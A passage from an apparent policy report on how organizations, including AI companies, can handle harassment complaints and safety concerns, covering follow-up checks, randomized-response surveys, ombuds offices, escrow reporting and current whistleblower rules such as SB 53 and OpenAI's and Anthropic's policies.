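People who hear nothing after making a report tend to assume nobody acted on it. Dobbin and Kalev say that complainants sometimes quit because they think their harasser faced no consequences, even when the employer has privately disciplined him. Regular updates could prevent some of these departures with little effort. However, updates cannot reveal everything, and colleagues who know about the case do not receive them.

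OpenAI's January 2026 policy improves on its earlier one by setting deadlines for acknowledging a report and providing updates. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the earlier policy had neither deadline.

Checking on someone after a case closes is meant to catch retaliation that the person may be reluctant to report. OpenAI's policy describes an optional check 30 to 45 days after closure for certain kinds of misconduct. Its examples don't include safety concerns, so a tester who challenges a launch may never get a check.

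One check after a month or so would also miss many forms of retaliation. A manager who resents a complaint in March can give the complainant a poor review in December. An employer could check again after six and twelve months, and compare her ratings, pay and assignments with those of similar colleagues. If her rating falls, someone other than the manager she reported should review her work. These checks are of little use unless the company has a plan for fixing the problems it finds. None of the four companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey listed specific remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or getting a job back.

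### Publishing outcomes

An organization can publish how many complaints it received, how many it substantiated and what action it took, without naming anyone. Staff would then hear about cases that ended well, which usually stay confidential. Dixon-Woods and colleagues recommend making outcomes visible, but they did not test this separately from the other reforms.

The number of reports is hard to interpret, as it was at Oxfam. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them.

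CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. The researchers found no evidence that heavier use led to more reports to regulators.

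The study doesn't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reporting and give people less reason to sue. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells these reporting systems, though that doesn't mean the results are wrong. The study still gives a board good reason not to panic when reports increase, and not to feel reassured when there are none.

AIWI suggests tracking several figures together, including the share of reports that are anonymous, how often people suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. If reports double, staff have probably become more trusting if the anonymous share has fallen, but the company may have a new problem if nearly all the reports are anonymous.

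### Ombuds offices and mediation

An ombuds office gives confidential advice from someone outside the chain of command. An engineer could ask what would happen if she reported her team lead, then decide whether to do it. She might learn how to confront him or move to another team. In some organizations, the ombuds can also speak to him or suggest changes to human resources. This suits people who want bad behavior to stop without starting a formal case.

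The same confidentiality can leave a serious offender in place. If three women separately ask for advice about the same man and none files a complaint, the ombuds may know of a pattern that managers cannot act on. Some services address this by giving employers totals by department. Few employers regularly use ombuds offices for harassment, and Dobbin and Kalev call for more research on how well they work.

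Mediation brings the complainant and the accused together to agree on a remedy. The United States Postal Service's mediation program aims to improve how the two sides listen to each other. Dobbin and Kalev cite a long-term study in which 90 percent of participants were satisfied and 30 percent of complainants said they had received an apology. But satisfaction doesn't show that the behavior stopped. Dobbin and Kalev also warn that mediation may be unsuitable when one person has much more power or when the only reasonable outcome is dismissal.

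Both approaches could also help with some safety disputes. An ombuds could tell a tester which committee can overrule her manager. Mediation makes less sense, because an agreement can satisfy both colleagues and still leave a model dangerous to the public.

### Surveys that hide who complained

A survey can protect people by deliberately recording some false answers. Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether their manager has harassed them, and tells them that a computer will record "yes" for a random fifth of people whatever they say. Five people answer yes. The computer also records a yes for 19 of the other 95, so the file contains 24. Only 5 of those 24, about 21 percent, are real complaints, so if the manager gets the file and confronts someone, that person can say the computer recorded the yes.

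The company can still estimate how many people complained, because it knows how often the computer adds a yes:

(0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 5%

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested this method by telephone with 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey, asking some directly about their supervisor and telling others that the survey would automatically record one answer in five as a yes. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* gives the results in percentage points.

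| Behavior by the supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with automatic yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose to more than three times the usual level. Two other approaches, having interviewers chat with workers first to build trust and not asking for the worker's team or supervisor, had no clear effect. The estimates assume that nobody falsely claimed to have been harassed, which seems reasonable given how few people were willing to report it.

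An older version of the method leaves the randomness to the person answering, who might roll a die and say yes if it lands on one or two. Frightened people often break that rule and say no anyway, so a yes becomes incriminating again. Having a computer supply the randomness avoids this problem, but staff have to believe that it works as described.

Chance also makes it harder to estimate the number of real complaints. If the computer assigned automatic yeses separately for each of the 100 employees, the total would typically vary by about four, nearly as many as the five real complaints. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this variation by aiming for exactly two automatic yeses in every ten consecutive responses.

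A company can't discipline a manager based on a "yes" that a computer may have generated, but the survey can show which departments have a problem and how widespread it is. At the clothing manufacturer, 72 percent of teams included at least one worker who had been threatened, so firing every offender was not realistic.

An AI company could use the same method to ask whether staff had kept quiet about a safety concern in the past three months. It would learn roughly how many concerns it was missing, and could then look for them with tests or interviews. It could also compare the numbers from before and after a badly handled misconduct case became known.

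### Escrow

An escrow system stores a complaint and releases it only when someone else names the same person, so nobody has to accuse a powerful colleague alone. Callisto, a service that employers and universities can subscribe to, time-stamps each complaint and can tell the complainant when someone else reports the same person. The complainant can then decide whether to file a formal complaint.

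Escrow works best against people who mistreat many others. Suppose victims decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of complaining openly but a 50 percent chance of leaving a complaint in escrow.

| People mistreated | Chance of at least one open complaint | Chance of at least two in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 81% |

Escrow's advantage depends on how much more willing it makes people to report. If only 30 percent of victims used it, the chance of a match among three victims would be 22 percent, lower than the chance of an open complaint.

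The Bangladeshi study suggests that many victims would wait a long time for a match. Only 8 percent of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had two or more, and the equivalent figure for physical harassment was 14 percent. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that employers need a process that can start with a single complaint. But their figures probably understate how often escrow would find a match, because they cover only about seven surveyed workers per team and only the past year. A harasser might also have mistreated someone who did not take part or who had since left.

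Two complaints are weaker evidence than they seem if the complainants have discussed the case and influenced each other. A complaint held in escrow for two years is also harder to investigate, and the accused may have forgotten details that would help him answer it.

Escrow would be a poor way to handle a safety concern. One tester may be the only person who has seen a model behave dangerously, and the company needs to know without waiting for a second person to report the same thing.

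### What current AI rules cover

California's SB 53 mainly protects reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of the law itself, so an engineer who reports harassment has to rely on ordinary employment law. SB 53 also requires developers to tell employees every year about their rights.

According to OpenAI's appendix for EU countries, the EU's general whistleblower directive protects people, including job applicants, former employees and suppliers, who report possible breaches of relevant EU law. It covers public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger or a failure to act on an earlier report. The Information reports that the EU AI Act also requires protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. These rules may still not protect a researcher whose safety concern involves no breach of EU law.

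The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help people whose concerns existing laws don't cover, particularly people outside California, but it had not become law by January 2026. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

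OpenAI expanded its policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. AIWI had reviewed the earlier version and made 13 recommendations, and it found that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the review. AIWI welcomed the separate category for AI safety concerns but found that the policy left out several parts of SB 53, such as monthly updates and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy.

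Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. This exception may not be enough, since many breaches could reflect badly on the officer even if the report does not accuse him. Anthropic does promise to monitor compliance and conduct internal and external reviews, which AIWI calls a first among frontier AI companies.

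The scope of Anthropic's reporting policy also depends on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company can change and which had reached version 3.4 by July. If the company removes a commitment, employees can no longer report a breach of it, even if they think the removal is dangerous.

| Rule | Misconduct | AI safety concerns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only breaches of the law itself | Catastrophic risks | Most lesser dangers |
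| EU directive | Breaches of relevant EU law | Breaches of relevant EU law | Dangers that break no such law |
| Federal bill | Not its purpose | Yes, if enacted | Not law as of January 2026 |
| OpenAI's policy | Yes | Yes, with a separate review | No appeal; unclear independence |
| Anthropic's published policy | Only breaches of its scaling policy | Only breaches of its scaling policy | Other policies unpublished |

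Company policies may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that they usually create no legal rights, because employment contracts let the company dismiss people at will. Contracts can also limit what people say. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports to regulators or within the company. OpenAI said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in specific mutual agreements.

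Some lawyers advise whistleblowers to avoid internal channels altogether. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. About 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases. If the two groups were otherwise alike, reporting internally first would multiply the risk of retaliation by about six:

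(95 / 75) / (5 / 25) ≈ 6.3

The two groups probably differ, since one consists of people whose cases succeeded and the other of people who suffered retaliation. An employer also can't retaliate against someone if it doesn't know they spoke up. The figures are a good reason to get legal advice before reporting something serious, but they don't show how dangerous it would be to use a well-run internal channel.

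### One channel or two

A single channel for misconduct claims and safety concerns is easier to find and use than separate ones. An employee doesn't have to decide whether an executive who lied about a test committed misconduct or created a safety problem, and related reports are easier to connect. Before its reforms, Johns Hopkins had several channels with different definitions of disruptive behavior, and its leaders considered better coordination essential.

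But AI safety concerns could be overlooked among complaints about conduct. In Stubben and Welch's data, 54.9 percent of reports concerned human resources, 8.1 percent workplace safety and only 0.7 percent accounting, although Congress had required public companies to have reporting systems for accounting concerns. If concerns about AI models are as rare, the people who answer a hotline will get little practice at recognizing an urgent one.

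Separate channels may also limit carry-over. In the earlier example, a badly handled complaint led the engineer to put the risk of reporting a safety concern at 40 percent, while a colleague who saw a weaker connection between the two kinds of report put it at 29 percent. If the engineer believed that a separate safety channel was independent and lowered her estimate to 29 percent, she would report any concern worth more than 17.4 to her (0.29 × 30 / 0.5), rather than 24.

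OpenAI combines the two approaches by using one hotline and separate reviews. This seems sensible for most reports, but when a complaint involves both conduct and safety, one person should be responsible for all of it. Staff also need a way around the hotline. AIWI notes that the policy offers no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. Such a route would let an employee who distrusts Compliance because of a harassment case still warn the committee about a model. Nobody has compared shared and separate channels in an AI organization, so these judgments rest on reasoning and on experience elsewhere.

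### Small nonprofits and large companies

A nonprofit with 15 employees can't run most of these systems by itself. Published outcomes would identify the people involved, and both versions of the survey would fail. If exactly three of the 15 people were given automatic yeses, a fourth yes would prove that someone had complained, and the manager might guess who. If the computer decided separately for each person, there would usually be between one and five automatic yeses, and no one could detect a single real complaint.

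Such a nonprofit mainly needs someone outside it who can receive complaints and start an investigation without the founder's permission. Several nonprofits could share the cost of a professional who has no other role in the community. Safe at Hopkins employs one investigator with administrative support in a system of about 32,000 employees, so one person could probably serve many small organizations. The nonprofits could also share an escrow system, which might find matches that no single employer would, because people in this field often move between organizations. They would have to agree in advance who may see a match and what that person can do about it.

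The same outside contact could also receive safety concerns, since two channels would be excessive for 15 people. She would need a technical adviser who does not depend on the founder or the nonprofit's main funder. With the adviser's help, she could find out, for example, whether the founder had withheld an embarrassing test result, even if she could not judge the result herself.

A large AI company can afford separate reviewers for conduct and safety, an ombuds office and regular surveys, and it has enough cases to publish totals without identifying anyone. It could test whether these measures work by introducing them in some offices a year before others. If staff in the first offices became more willing to report both harassment and safety concerns, the company would have better evidence than any now available.
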